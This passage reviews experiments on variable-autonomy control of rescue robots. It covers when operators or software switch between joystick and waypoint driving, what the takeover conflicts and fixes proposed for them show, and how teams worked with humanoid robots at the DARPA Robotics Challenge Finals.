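An operator who hands over only for the last part finishes in 170 seconds, 30 seconds faster than the better of the two drivers alone. But if the operator hesitates for three seconds at each press of the button, ten presses use up the whole gain. And if the laser fails while the operator is on the radio, switching helps little, because neither the robot nor the operator can drive well.

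### Waypoints alone did not free the driver's eyes

An earlier comparison on a real robot shows why an operator might want both levels. Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies, in *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, used the chassis of a PackBot, a tracked robot that armies have deployed. One experienced driver at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took it over two outdoor courses, an easy one on paved roads and a hard one with grass, a kerb, a narrow path and two flights of stairs. The driver made two runs on each course with the joystick alone and two with more autonomy, which included waypoint driving and, on the hard course, automatic stair climbing.

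| Course and control | Run times | Share of time operating the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, joystick | 264 s, 380 s | 99%, 92% |
| Easy, waypoints | 355 s, 370 s | 30%, 26% |
| Hard, joystick | 423 s, 459 s | 81%, 79% |
| Hard, waypoints, stair climbing and some joystick | 448 s, 488 s | 51%, 45% |

The extra autonomy cut the share of time the driver spent on the controls by about 70% on the easy course and 40% on the hard one. It did not shorten the runs. The robot usually drove faster between waypoints than the driver would have dared to by hand, but the driver could only choose waypoints visible in the current camera picture, so the robot kept stopping while the driver picked the next one. One run took only 264 seconds because the driver took risks.

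On the hard course, the driver still had to steer by hand off the kerb, which the robot would have taken too fast, and around the landings between the stairs. The driver also watched the screen throughout every run. The software could not detect a drop, such as the edge of a sunken planter, or tell that a car was moving. Morfopoulos and colleagues call this need for constant attention a critical flaw. This is another case in which the operator gave fewer inputs but had to pay just as much attention to the robot.

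Two runs per condition by one driver are too few to estimate the savings precisely. More importantly, nobody tested what happened when the driver looked away, because the robot might have been wrecked. A simulated robot makes that test possible.

### A maze that troubles each driver in turn

The Birmingham team had first run a pilot study with a real robot in a real maze. *Towards the principled study of variable autonomy* (2015) showed that many things other than the level of autonomy could change the results. Daylight altered the camera picture, the battery's charge altered the top speed, and operators explored in different directions, so the robot's map showed them different things at different times.

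For the 2016 experiment, Chiou and colleagues therefore simulated the robot and an 11 by 13.5 metre maze with only one route through it, and gave every operator the same finished map. Operators drove to the far end and back, seeing only the map and the robot's camera feed.

In one part of the maze, the software added random errors to the laser's distance measurements. In another, the experimenter handed the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and the operator had to say whether the shapes were the same object rotated or mirror images. The robot passed through both areas on the way out and on the way back, so the software and the operator each had trouble driving twice, but never at the same time.

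In pilot tests, people were told to do both jobs as well as they could, but they ignored the cards or guessed the answers to keep driving. The researchers therefore told participants to put the cards first and drive at the same time only if they could manage it. They also penalised wrong answers and offered a gift voucher for the best combined performance.

Twenty-four people took part, and 23 produced usable data. Most had experience of driving, video games or mobile robots. Before the experiment, each had to complete a training course once under each form of control, within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with both the noise and the cards. Each then drove the maze with the joystick alone, with waypoints alone and with the button, in an order that varied between participants.

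| Average per run | Joystick | Waypoints | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time for ten cards | 41.7 s | 39.5 s | 39.3 s |
| Wrong answers on ten cards | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| NASA-TLX | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

People with the button finished fastest and had about a quarter as many collisions as people with only the joystick. In recordings of the joystick runs, most collisions happened when people tried to drive and do the cards at the same time. People with the button could let the robot drive while they did the cards, and could take over when the laser became unreliable.

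The gain in time over the joystick was small, at 16 seconds or just under 4%. It was statistically significant, but the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so the result deserves some caution. They also calculated a combined score that added ten seconds for each collision, which widened the gap to about 35 seconds. More than half of that gap comes from the penalty, and a crew could reasonably choose a different one, since hitting a plywood wall might do no harm but hitting a damaged column could end the mission.

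Sixteen seconds is also much less than the button could have saved someone who parked the robot to do the cards, because the two sets of cards took about 83 seconds per joystick run. Many people probably kept the robot moving during the cards and accepted the collisions, or left the robot in charge when they would have driven faster and so lost some of the time they had gained.

The waypoint runs were slower than the joystick runs, even though the experimenter told the operator to free the robot with the joystick when it got badly stuck. Without that help, driving by waypoints alone would have done even worse.

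### Less workload, but no faster on the cards

Operators reported the lowest workload with waypoints alone, which was also the slowest way through the maze. With the button, their NASA-TLX score was about 13% lower than with the joystick but 18% higher than with waypoints alone. Chiou and colleagues suggest that deciding when to switch adds to the workload. Participants said the button was more stressful and demanding than driving by waypoints, but also more fun, and many strongly preferred it. A designer who chose the mode with the lowest workload score would therefore have rejected the one that many operators liked best.

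The card results differed from the questionnaire results. People took 33.2 seconds for ten cards without a robot to think about, and around 40 seconds in all three driving conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Even when the robot drove itself, having it on the screen seems to have distracted people enough to slow them down.

Handing over the driving may still have saved attention. The researchers had told participants to put the card task first, so any strain was more likely to appear in the driving, as it did in the collisions. If they had told participants to put the driving first, the difference might have appeared in the card results instead. A rescuer also has to choose which task to put first when a colleague asks a question over the radio while the robot is moving.

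The experiment favoured the button in several ways. The noise and the cards came in fixed places and never together, so operators could learn when to switch. In a collapsed building, dust can disturb the laser and obscure the camera picture at the same time. The map was complete, while a rescuer's map may be missing or out of date. The operators did not have to search for anything, whereas a searcher who hands over the driving may lose the chance to stop and look more closely. In a later test with a real robot in a university building, operators with the button again finished faster than with the joystick alone and reported less workload, which partly addresses the doubt about simulation.

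### Why operators press the button

A second paper, *Human-initiative variable autonomy* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), analysed how people used the two levels and how often they switched between them. Chiou and colleagues later summarised the reasons for switching as habit, context and falling performance.

Most operators had a level of autonomy that they instinctively went back to. Some may have preferred the joystick because they distrusted the software or liked to be in control. Operators who switched because of context expected trouble and acted before it came, for example by taking the joystick when noise began to appear in the laser readings. An operator who took over only once the robot was stuck was responding to falling performance.

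Operators switched far more often than the maze required. Four presses per run were enough, whether someone preferred the joystick and handed over control for each set of cards, or preferred waypoints and took control for each trip through the noise. The 16 participants whom the team later invited back averaged 10.4 presses per run (standard deviation 8.6). Some of the extra presses may have been sensible, such as taking over to correct a poor route. But when software later did all the switching on the same course, it changed the level only about three times per run.

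People who switched more often did not drive better or finish the cards sooner. The robot drove for 58% of the time on average, and its share of the driving had almost no correlation with the driving score (r = 0.05). The most likely explanation is that the timing of switches matters more than their number. One handover just before the cards would help a lot, while five in an empty corridor would take some attention and bring no benefit. People who were having difficulty may also have switched more, which would hide any benefit from their good switches. With so few participants, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a modest effect of switching could have gone unnoticed.

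How often people switched seems to be partly a personal habit. When the 16 participants returned seven months later to use a version in which the software could also switch, those who had pressed the button often the first time did so again (r = 0.85). The share of the run they left to the robot was much less consistent (r = 0.20). Chiou (2017), in *Flexible robotic control*, also stresses personality, trust and the operator's understanding of the system. A high number of switches in a rescue exercise log is therefore poor evidence of either skill or confusion unless the reader knows how that operator usually drives.

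Operators with the button have a good chance of passing the checks for meaningful control. The screen showed the active level and the robot's planned route, and the operator could take over at any time. But the researchers did not report asking operators during a run who was driving, or counting how often they pushed the joystick when it had no effect.

The design also depends on the operator noticing that a switch is needed. Chiou and colleagues point out that the operator may be too absorbed by the cause of the trouble to hand over the driving. Unlike a stack of cards on the desk, a radio conversation that gradually becomes more complicated is not an obvious cue, and the operator may realise only when it ends that the robot has been standing still.

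### Practice was worth as much as the button

The 2016 participants had trained to a set standard but may still have been learning. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* examined this with 20 people and a larger simulated maze, which was 24 metres square and had a victim at the far end. Ten people changed the level of autonomy with the button, as before. For the other ten, the software could also change it.

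Participants trained for 20 to 25 minutes in a different maze and had to pass a test like the one in 2016. Each person then drove to the victim and back five times. On every run, the laser noise and the shape puzzles each lasted 30 seconds and started unpredictably, though still never together. People therefore couldn't learn where to expect them, so any improvement was more likely to reflect skill.

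| Average completion time | First run | Fifth run | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator may switch | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| The software may also switch | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

Both groups were significantly faster by the fifth run. In the group that controlled its own switching, practice saved 10.7 seconds, or just under 4%, the same percentage that the button had saved over the joystick in 2016. The 2016 experiment varied the order of conditions, which mostly protects its comparison from the effect of practice. Zhang and colleagues' comparison lacks this protection because everyone drove manually first.

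Practice also made completion times in the same group less varied. Their standard deviation fell from 23.8 seconds on the first run to 6.1 on the fifth. If an experiment compared two designs with ten people on each and this much variation in both groups, a first-run difference would have to be about 22 seconds to be statistically significant. By the fifth run, about 6 seconds would be enough. Novices vary so much, even after the same training, that a short experiment with them may miss a real benefit.

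In the group that did its own switching, collisions fell from 0.5 to 0.1 per run and button presses from 4.7 to 3.0, but neither change was statistically significant. This group did no better on the puzzles with practice. The other group got more puzzles right on the fifth run than in an earlier test without driving, and the researchers took this as a sign that people had learned to rely on the software. But relying on the software could at best make driving as undemanding as not driving, so this group probably beat its earlier score partly by getting better at the puzzles.

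The expert was one of the experimenters and made one run with each system. The researchers treated the expert's times as the limit of what practice could achieve, and concluded that the participants had not reached it after an hour and a quarter. One person's times give only a rough estimate of that limit, but the conclusion fits an earlier study of remote driving through gaps, in which people were still improving after an hour.

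The expert also left less of the driving to the robot. With human-initiative control, the expert used waypoints for 63% of the run, compared with 79% for participants on their fifth run, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the other system, the figures were 59% and 77%, and the difference was significant. Skilled teleoperators in the early Idaho test also preferred to drive directly. An experiment with novices may therefore overestimate how much professional crews will use the automation.

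It is harder to say whether novices also overestimate its benefit. Practice might make the joystick so easy to use that the button helps little, or it might teach operators to switch at better moments so that the button helps more. The experiment on practice had no group that used the joystick alone, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show whether the work came to feel easier, because participants filled in the NASA-TLX only after the last run.

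When each person in an experiment tries every design, *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* recommends comparing at most three, varying their order and, where possible, training people until their performance levels off. The right amount of training also depends on who will use the robot. The operators at Fukushima had only brief instruction before they drove robots into the damaged plant, so a test with beginners may represent an emergency like that quite well. A fire brigade that drills with its robot every month needs results from people who have already stopped improving.

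## The Birmingham experiments in which the robot may also take over

An operator who is too busy to notice that the level of autonomy should change won't press the button to change it. In 2021, Chiou and colleagues published a mixed-initiative system that keeps the button and the same two levels but adds software that can also switch between them. In a simulated maze, people finished sooner with this system than with the button alone. In a real building, the software and the operators kept taking control from each other, and researchers have been working on that problem since.

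### How the software decides to switch

The software does not measure whether the operator is tired or busy. It measures how much speed the robot is losing on the way to its goal:

1. The operator clicks a goal on the map. A second copy of the route planner, which does not control the robot, works out the best way there. It uses a clean map, without laser noise or unexpected obstacles.
2. This ideal planner reports how fast the robot should be moving at that moment. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed, and the difference is the error, e.
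3. The software smooths the error over time, so that a brief pause does not count as a failure.
4. If the smoothed error rises above 0.07 metres a second, the software changes the level.

The smoothing formula is

E_t = 0.06 · e_t + 0.94 · E_(t−1)

Each new value of the smoothed error, E_t, is made up of 6% of the latest error and 94% of the previous smoothed value.

Suppose the operator lets go of the joystick to look at something else, and the robot stops. Its top speed is 0.4 metres a second, but each new command can change its speed by only 0.1, so the planner asks a stationary robot for 0.1 and the error stays at 0.1. If the smoothed error starts from zero, then after t updates it is

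E_t = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94^t)

| Update | Smoothed error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 m/s |
| 5 | 0.027 m/s |
| 10 | 0.046 m/s |
| 19 | 0.069 m/s |
| 20 | 0.071 m/s |

The software takes over at the 20th update, which would be two seconds after the robot stopped if there are ten updates a second. A half-second pause would raise the smoothed error only to 0.027, and the error would fall once the robot moved again. A robot that is always 0.06 metres a second too slow never triggers a change, because the smoothed error cannot rise above the error itself.

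Control can pass from the operator to the robot or from the robot to the operator. Chiou and colleagues assume that whichever takes over is willing to do so and able to fix the problem. The software doesn't check this, so it may give control to an operator who isn't looking.

To choose the numbers 0.06 and 0.07, the researchers replayed recordings from the 2016 experiment, in which only the operator could switch. They tried many combinations and scored each by how closely the software's switches would have matched the operator's in time, with an extra penalty for any switch more than five seconds from a real one. The threshold therefore reflects roughly how much lost speed operators had tolerated before they pressed the button. But those operators had also pressed it out of habit, so the researchers partly fitted the software to presses unrelated to speed.

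### Why the first version interrupted too often

In a small pilot test, this version changed the level of autonomy so often that Chiou and colleagues judged it intrusive and impractical. It reacted to any lasting loss of speed, whatever the cause. An idle robot and one that the operator is carefully backing out of a corner both produce the maximum error. Taking over helps when the robot is idle, but when the operator is backing it out, taking over interrupts the manoeuvre and may cause a collision.

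The researchers replaced the single threshold with fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to another. A smoothed error of 0.07, for example, counts as 25% "large" and 67% "medium". There are three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, leave the level alone.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the level alone.

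The system applies the rule that fits best. Under the published definitions, "large" fits better than "medium" above about 0.074 metres a second, so the stalled robot in the example would trigger a change at the 22nd update instead of the 20th. The fuzzy categories therefore delay a takeover only slightly. The exception for reversing matters more to the operator, who can now back out of a tight space without losing control halfway.

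After each change of level, the software also resets the smoothed error and waits a couple of seconds before it can switch again. At each change, an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning sounds, a synthetic voice announces the new level, and a message appears on the screen.

### Faster in the maze, seven months later

The 16 people who came back after the 2016 experiment drove the same maze, with the same laser noise and cards. After new training, each person made one run with mixed initiative and one in which only the software could change the level. The order of the two runs varied between people. The researchers compared these runs with the same people's earlier runs with the button.

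| Average per run | Only the operator may switch (seven months earlier) | Either may switch | Only the software may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for ten cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| NASA-TLX | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

With mixed initiative, people finished about 44 seconds sooner than they had with the button alone, and their NASA-TLX score was about a quarter lower. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in collisions was not. People also worked through the cards about as fast as when they had no robot to drive. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful."

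Everyone used the button first and the new software seven months later. By then they had driven this maze three times and done two rounds of training. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement. They point out that people also finished sooner when only the software could switch, which better-timed button presses cannot explain. But practice may also have made those people better at using the joystick, steering through this maze and matching the shapes.

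In the mixed-initiative runs, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes of level, and the operators made the rest. To account for the whole gain, each of the software's switches would have had to save about 34 seconds. That is possible if the operator would otherwise have parked the robot for a whole set of cards, but this is unlikely to have happened on every run. Knowing that the software would step in may have helped more than the switches did, because operators could concentrate on the cards without worrying about the robot.

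In mixed initiative, people who left more of the driving to the robot did worse (r = 0.63 between the robot's share of the driving and a score combining time and collisions). The software may still have helped by getting a neglected robot moving.

The experiment on practice gives a fairer comparison because each group used only one system. The two groups were about equally fast. Workload on the NASA-TLX was actually higher with mixed initiative (37.5) than with the button alone (31), although the difference was not statistically significant. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* concludes that practice was partly responsible for the earlier gain. The software also had less opportunity to help here, since the shape puzzles took up less of each run.

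The same 20 people answered six questions about trust after every run. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, found that trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 between the first and fifth runs in the mixed-initiative group. Ratings of how well the person and the robot understood each other's intentions rose from 4.15 to 4.8. People who gave higher ratings for understanding pressed the button less and finished sooner. These correlations, among ten people, don't show whether understanding made people faster or smooth runs made them rate understanding higher. People also judged for themselves whether they had perceived the robot's intentions accurately, which is weaker evidence of understanding than having them predict its next move.

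### A search in a real building

In the second experiment of the 2021 article, 12 people drove a real wheeled robot through a corridor, an open area and two offices at the University of Birmingham. They had to visit three places in a fixed order, stop in the middle of each, and look for one victim (a toy meerkat if alive, a teddy bear if dead) and one hazard sign. After leaving each place, they marked on a paper floor plan what they had found and the route the robot had taken.

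The building caused problems for both drivers. A box that was not on the map narrowed one office doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the picture and the commands. Each person made three runs, one with the joystick only, one with the button and one with mixed initiative. The order varied, so practice could not give one system an advantage as it had in the maze.

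| Average per run | Joystick only | Only the operator may switch | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| NASA-TLX | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Time to mark the floor plan | 60.3 s | 54.0 s | 54.8 s |
| Mistakes on the floor plan | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Changes of level | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

The button saved 38 seconds over the joystick alone and reduced the workload score by a third, both statistically significant differences. Mixed initiative fell between the two on both measures. Its completion time was not significantly different from either, and its workload score was lower than the joystick's (p = 0.05) but not significantly different from the button's. With only 12 people, the experiment was too small to rule out that mixed initiative was somewhat better or worse than the button, but mixed initiative no longer had the large advantage it had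 in the maze.

The clearest difference was that the level of autonomy changed six more times per run with mixed initiative than with the button alone. The software made 3.4 changes per run, and the operators made 11.7, up from 9.1. Operators therefore made about three extra changes for every four the software made, as one would expect if they were undoing most of its decisions.

Runs in which the software switched control more often also took longer (r = 0.68). Chiou and colleagues suggest that the struggle for control may have slowed people down, or that people who were already slow may have triggered more help. The second explanation must account for some of the correlation, because the software switches control when the robot is losing speed. The researchers could separate the two by replaying the button-only runs through the software, as they did to set its threshold. If the people who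 triggered many switches would have done so in those runs too, slow driving would be the more likely cause.

### When the operator stops to read a sign

Suppose the operator has clicked the middle of an office as the goal and is driving there with the joystick. A hazard sign comes into view, but its letters are too small to read, so the operator turns aside and stops in front of it. The ideal planner's goal is still the middle of the room. With ten updates a second, the software takes over about two seconds after the robot stops. The alarm sounds, the robot drives off towards its old goal, and the sign goes out of view.

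The operator presses the button and drives back. The software then waits a couple of seconds and starts measuring again from zero, so if the robot stands still in front of the sign, the software takes over again about four seconds later. An operator who needs ten seconds to read the sign could lose control of the robot twice more. Chiou and colleagues found that the waiting period did not prevent the conflict, because operators needed longer to finish what they were doing.

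The software correctly detected that the robot had stopped making progress towards the middle of the room, but the operator no longer wanted to go there. The operator could have clicked a new goal beside the sign, but few people would want to stop and update the map just to take a closer look. As with the Idaho robot's automatic "get unstuck" routine, the operator and the software each acted sensibly, but the software had no information about what the operator intended, and the operator didn't know what the software was going to do.

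The narrowed doorway caused a similar problem. Some operators struggled to squeeze past the box, and the software classified their slow progress as a failure and took over. But the researchers had put the box in the doorway to make autonomous driving difficult, and it was not on the map. The software therefore took control where it had less information than the operator.

The researchers had made every victim and sign visible from the middle of the room, but people still moved closer to look. In rubble, a searcher has to move closer constantly, because a dusty hand may be all that shows of a victim. The experiment therefore probably understates how often such software would interrupt a real search. Many participants said that they generally trusted the software and that some of its switches of control made sense, but also that it was intrusive and kept them from driving freely. Others thought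 the software unnecessary because the button was so easy to use.

The operator could take back control of the robot at any moment but could not stop the software from taking over again. The system does well on the first check for meaningful control, whether the operator knows who is driving. It does worse on prediction, because the screen showed the current level of autonomy and the planned route but not how close the software was to taking over. It also does poorly on redirection, because the robot kept returning to a goal that the operator had given up.

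### Fewer conflicts, but no faster runs

Chiou and colleagues thought the software needed more context about what the operator is trying to do and whether the operator is free to drive. The exception for reversing is a simple example of using such context, but looking at signs, squeezing through gaps, and so on would each need a separate exception. Predicting the operator's intentions is a more general solution.

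In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) added information about the operator's state and intended destination to the 2021 software. They compared the two versions with 13 people in simulation. The new version reduced conflicts, collisions and changes of level, but did not significantly change completion time or workload. The collision result is uncertain because the paper describes it as significant but gives a p-value of 0.23, which would not be significant.

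People also differ in how much intervention they will accept. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had a robot estimate during a game how willing its partner was to accept its help, and adjust its behaviour to match. This improved the team's performance and the person's trust in the robot. The result suggests that one fixed threshold for every operator is a poor choice. However, the game involved a series of decisions, so the study does not show that the method would work for someone steering a robot through a doorway.

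The software can also try to switch before trouble starts. The 2021 version reacts only after the robot has lost speed, when the operator may already be halfway through solving the problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) divided the robot's route into stretches and estimated how well it would cope with each if the operator drove and if the software did. Their measure, "robot health", combines several signs that the robot is in difficulty. Before each stretch, the software chose the level of autonomy with the better expected health, and the operator could overrule it.

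Fourteen people drove a simulated robot over uneven ground and through laser noise with both kinds of software. An experimenter counted a conflict whenever the operator reversed one of the software's switches within two seconds. Participants also said "conflict" aloud when they disagreed with a switch.

| Average per run | 2021 software | Predictive software |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
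| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Changes of level | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Completion time | 170.9 s | 177.8 s |
| NASA-TLX | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Time per shape puzzle | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

Each conflict involves two changes of level, one by the software and one by the operator undoing it. On the experimenter's count, conflicts accounted for about 13 of the 14 changes in an average run with the 2021 software. With the predictive software, they accounted for between four and five changes out of 12.

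Conflicts fell 55% by the operators' count and 65% by the experimenter's. Nine of the 14 people preferred the predictive software, four had no preference, and one preferred the old version. But people did not finish sooner or report significantly less workload, and they took about a third longer on each puzzle. Ramesh and colleagues think this was because the predictive software left them driving by hand for 45% of the run, compared with 36% with the old version. They had also told participants to put the robot's safety ahead of the puzzles.

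The researchers told the predictive software in advance what kind of trouble each stretch contained, so it did not have to recognise noise or rough ground for itself, as it would in a disaster. The experimenter also set the waypoints, and nobody was searching for anything. The test shows that operators object less to well-timed switches, but it could not show whether the software would avoid taking control while they read a sign.

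In both experiments, operators had fewer conflicts but did not finish sooner. Undoing a switch may take only a second or two, which would be hard to detect in 13 or 14 people whose times vary by about 20 seconds. A conflict could still matter if it happens beside a drop or makes the operator stop using the software altogether, but neither experiment tested for this.

### Asking first, giving reasons or letting the person decide

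Even good predictions are sometimes wrong, so Chiou and colleagues also proposed that the operator and the software should negotiate before the level of autonomy changes. For example, the operator could refuse in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software could insist if the situation was critical. The idea came from research on cars that negotiate evasive manoeuvres with their drivers. Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) formalised it in *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a separate module that settles disagreements, with an interface through which the operator can take part.

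A single question would be enough for the operator in front of the sign. The software could announce that it will drive on in five seconds unless the operator presses a button to stay. But frequent questions could be as disruptive as frequent takeovers, and the software needs a default for when nobody answers. If it waits, as the Idaho robot did, the robot stands idle, which mixed initiative was supposed to prevent. If it drives on, it may take over from someone who was concentrating too hard to reply.

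Giving reasons for a switch demands less of the operator than negotiating, but doesn't settle who controls the robot. From the message "No progress towards goal", the operator could at least learn why the robot had driven away from the sign, and that clicking a new goal would help. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023) describes a related aid, an on-screen bar that shows the robot's health as in a video game. Most operators preferred to have it, but it took more perceptual effort, which is a real drawback for people already watching a camera picture and a map. The bar also shows only that the robot is in difficulty, so the operator still has to work out why.

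Explaining to operators why the software acts may matter more as the software improves. The one person who preferred the 2021 software in Ramesh and colleagues' test said that its silly mistakes were easy to spot and correct, whereas the predictive software might make smarter mistakes that would be harder to detect. Participants had not been told how either version worked. An operator who knows that the 2021 software reacts to lost speed can guess what will trigger it, but the predictive software combines several measurements for the ground ahead, so its decisions are much harder to guess.

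A simpler remedy is to give the operator the final say. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) sets out a mathematical theory in which control passes from the person to the robot only if both agree, but the person can take it back without the robot's consent. While the robot is driving, the theory compares the expected future cost of leaving it in charge with the cost of having the person drive. Reduced to single numbers, the person takes over when the advantage of human control exceeds

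H / p

Here H is a penalty the designer sets, and p is the person's tendency to override the robot. If H is 2, an alert operator with p = 0.5 takes over once the advantage reaches 4, while a tired or very trusting operator with p = 0.1 waits until it reaches 20. The same robot may therefore drive badly for much longer under the second operator.

This rule would end the struggle over the hazard sign, because the software could not take the robot from an operator who wanted to keep it. It would also remove most of the benefit for operators who have stopped paying attention, since they would have to agree to a handover they hadn't realised they needed. The case for letting software act alone is strongest when the operator cannot answer at all. Chiou and colleagues argue that mixed initiative would be worth having even if it were no faster than the button, because the software could take over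 when the radio link fails or the operator is incapacitated, but they tested neither situation. A rule that gave the operator the final say while the link worked, and let the software act when it failed, would keep that benefit without most of the conflict.

### A robot that asks for help instead of taking over

In other systems, the robot can hand work to the operator but does not take work over. *Investigating Human-Robot Teams for Learning-Based Semi-autonomous Control* (Hong, Igharoro and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for teams of rescue robots that one operator supervises. The controller uses hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a job into smaller tasks, and it also learns how to divide those tasks among the robots. When a task is failing, the system requests help from the operator.

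In the Birmingham experiments, the operator and the software had equal authority to take control of a single robot, and the software checked for lost speed whichever of them was driving. In Hong and colleagues' design, the robots do the work by default, and the operator steps in where they fail. Their software would not take control from an operator who stopped to read a sign, because it does not correct the operator's driving.

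The Birmingham software can also hand a stalled robot to the operator by changing the level of autonomy and sounding an alarm. If the robot requested help instead, the operator could finish speaking on the radio before taking over. Requests work well only if the robot can wait safely and can detect that it is failing. A robot will usually detect that it is stuck against a wall, but if it misses a victim as it drives past, it will report a successful search.

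The operator also faces different difficulties with a team of robots. Someone who has been driving a robot the whole time knows how it got into trouble, but someone called in to help has to work that out from the camera picture and the map. If two robots request help at once, one has to wait. The Birmingham software had no information about the operator's existing workload, but a learned controller could in principle take it into account before requesting help.

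## Humanoid robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

A robot can also propose a movement and wait for the operator to approve it. This is slower than letting the robot act immediately, but the operator sees the plan in advance and neither takes control from the other. Teams used this arrangement in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The contest began with a simulated round in June 2013, continued with the Trials in Florida that December and ended with the Finals in California in June 2015. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) collects DARPA's account of the last round and reports by many of the teams.

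### Eight tasks over a bad link

In the Finals, 23 teams had an hour each to complete eight tasks worth one point apiece. The robot had to drive a small utility vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb four steps. The operators could not see the robot directly. If it fell, the team could lift it but had to wait at least ten minutes before continuing. Each team made two runs, and the better one counted.

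DARPA treated the valve, wall, surprise and rubble tasks as indoor work and degraded the radio link for them. A slow connection of 9,600 bits per second always worked. A fast one, which carried data only from the robot to the operators, opened for one second at a time, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds in between. The blackouts got shorter during the run and stopped after about 45 minutes, so a team that relied on plain teleoperation could still score if it waited.

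The slow connection suited short commands. Seven numbers can describe a valve's position, orientation and size, and at 32 bits each they would take about 0.02 seconds to send. A compressed 50-kilobyte picture would take 42 seconds.

Three teams completed all eight tasks: KAIST from South Korea, the Florida research institute IHMC, and Tartan Rescue from Carnegie Mellon University. The winning run took 44 minutes, while an unathletic person could finish the course in about two minutes. Robots fell 26 times over the two days, and only Tartan Rescue's robot got up without human help.

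No team completed any task fully autonomously. Spenko and colleagues think this was partly because autonomy is hard and partly because of the rules. The degraded communications link was predictable, teams could use as many operators as they liked, and they knew most of the tasks well enough to rehearse them. A fire crew has none of these advantages, so the contest is weak evidence of how much autonomy a real emergency would require.

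### Approving the robot's plan at the valve

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, found that the leading teams divided the work in much the same way. The operator pointed out what mattered in the scene, and software planned the movements. With a system like IHMC's, turning the valve went roughly like this:

1. The robot stops in front of the valve and sends a camera picture and a laser scan, which appear on the operator's screen as a three-dimensional scene.
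2. The operator places a model of the valve wheel in the scene and lines it up with the scan. In many other teams' systems, the operator only marked the area and software worked out the exact position and size.
3. The software plans how the arm should reach the wheel and turn it.
4. A virtual arm on the screen goes through the planned movement.
5. If the path looks clear, the operator approves it and the real arm moves. Otherwise the operator adjusts the model or the grip, and the software plans again.

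IHMC's main operator, John Carff, described the last step to a reporter in *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*: "Yes, that's not going to collide with anything, so go for it."

IHMC also had software to recognise the valve, but it was not reliable or accurate enough to use in the contest. A person could do this almost instantly. By contrast, working out a path for every joint of an arm is easy for software but tedious for a person with a joystick.

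The preview can't show whether the model of the valve is in the right place, because the virtual arm reaches for the virtual valve and the movement looks right either way. If the hand grips the real rim but the centre of the model is 3 centimetres too far to the left, then after half a turn the plan will put the hand 6 centimetres from the part of the rim it gripped. The hand will slip off or drag on the wheel hard enough to unbalance the robot. The operator therefore has to check the model against the scan as well as the path against obstacles.

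All this checking takes time. IHMC's engineers timed how long their robot was moving and how long it stood still in their second run, which earned all eight points:

| Task | Moving (min:s) | Still (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1:04 | – |
| Getting out of the vehicle | 2:01 | 3:09 |
| Door | 1:26 | 1:57 |
| Valve | 2:13 | 3:29 |
| Cutting the wall | 4:21 | 8:36 |
| Surprise task | 2:59 | 5:29 |
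| Rubble | 2:08 | 4:49 |
| Stairs | 1:37 | 5:08 |
| Whole run | 17:49 | 32:37 |

Doubling the robot's speed would have saved about nine minutes, while halving the pauses would have saved sixteen. The blackouts caused some of the pauses. But on the stairs, where DARPA did not degrade the link, the robot stood still three-quarters of the time while the operator checked where its feet were. Driving had no pauses because the operator steered continuously with the arrow keys.

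### Which designs scored better

Researchers observed the operators at both the Trials and the Finals. Yanco, Norton and colleagues (2015) studied eight teams in *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*. They broke the tasks into steps and recorded critical incidents, what the operators said, how many operators there were and how they controlled the robot. Teams tended to do better if they had more automation, fewer operators, and displays that combined data from several sensors, such as laser points drawn over a camera image.

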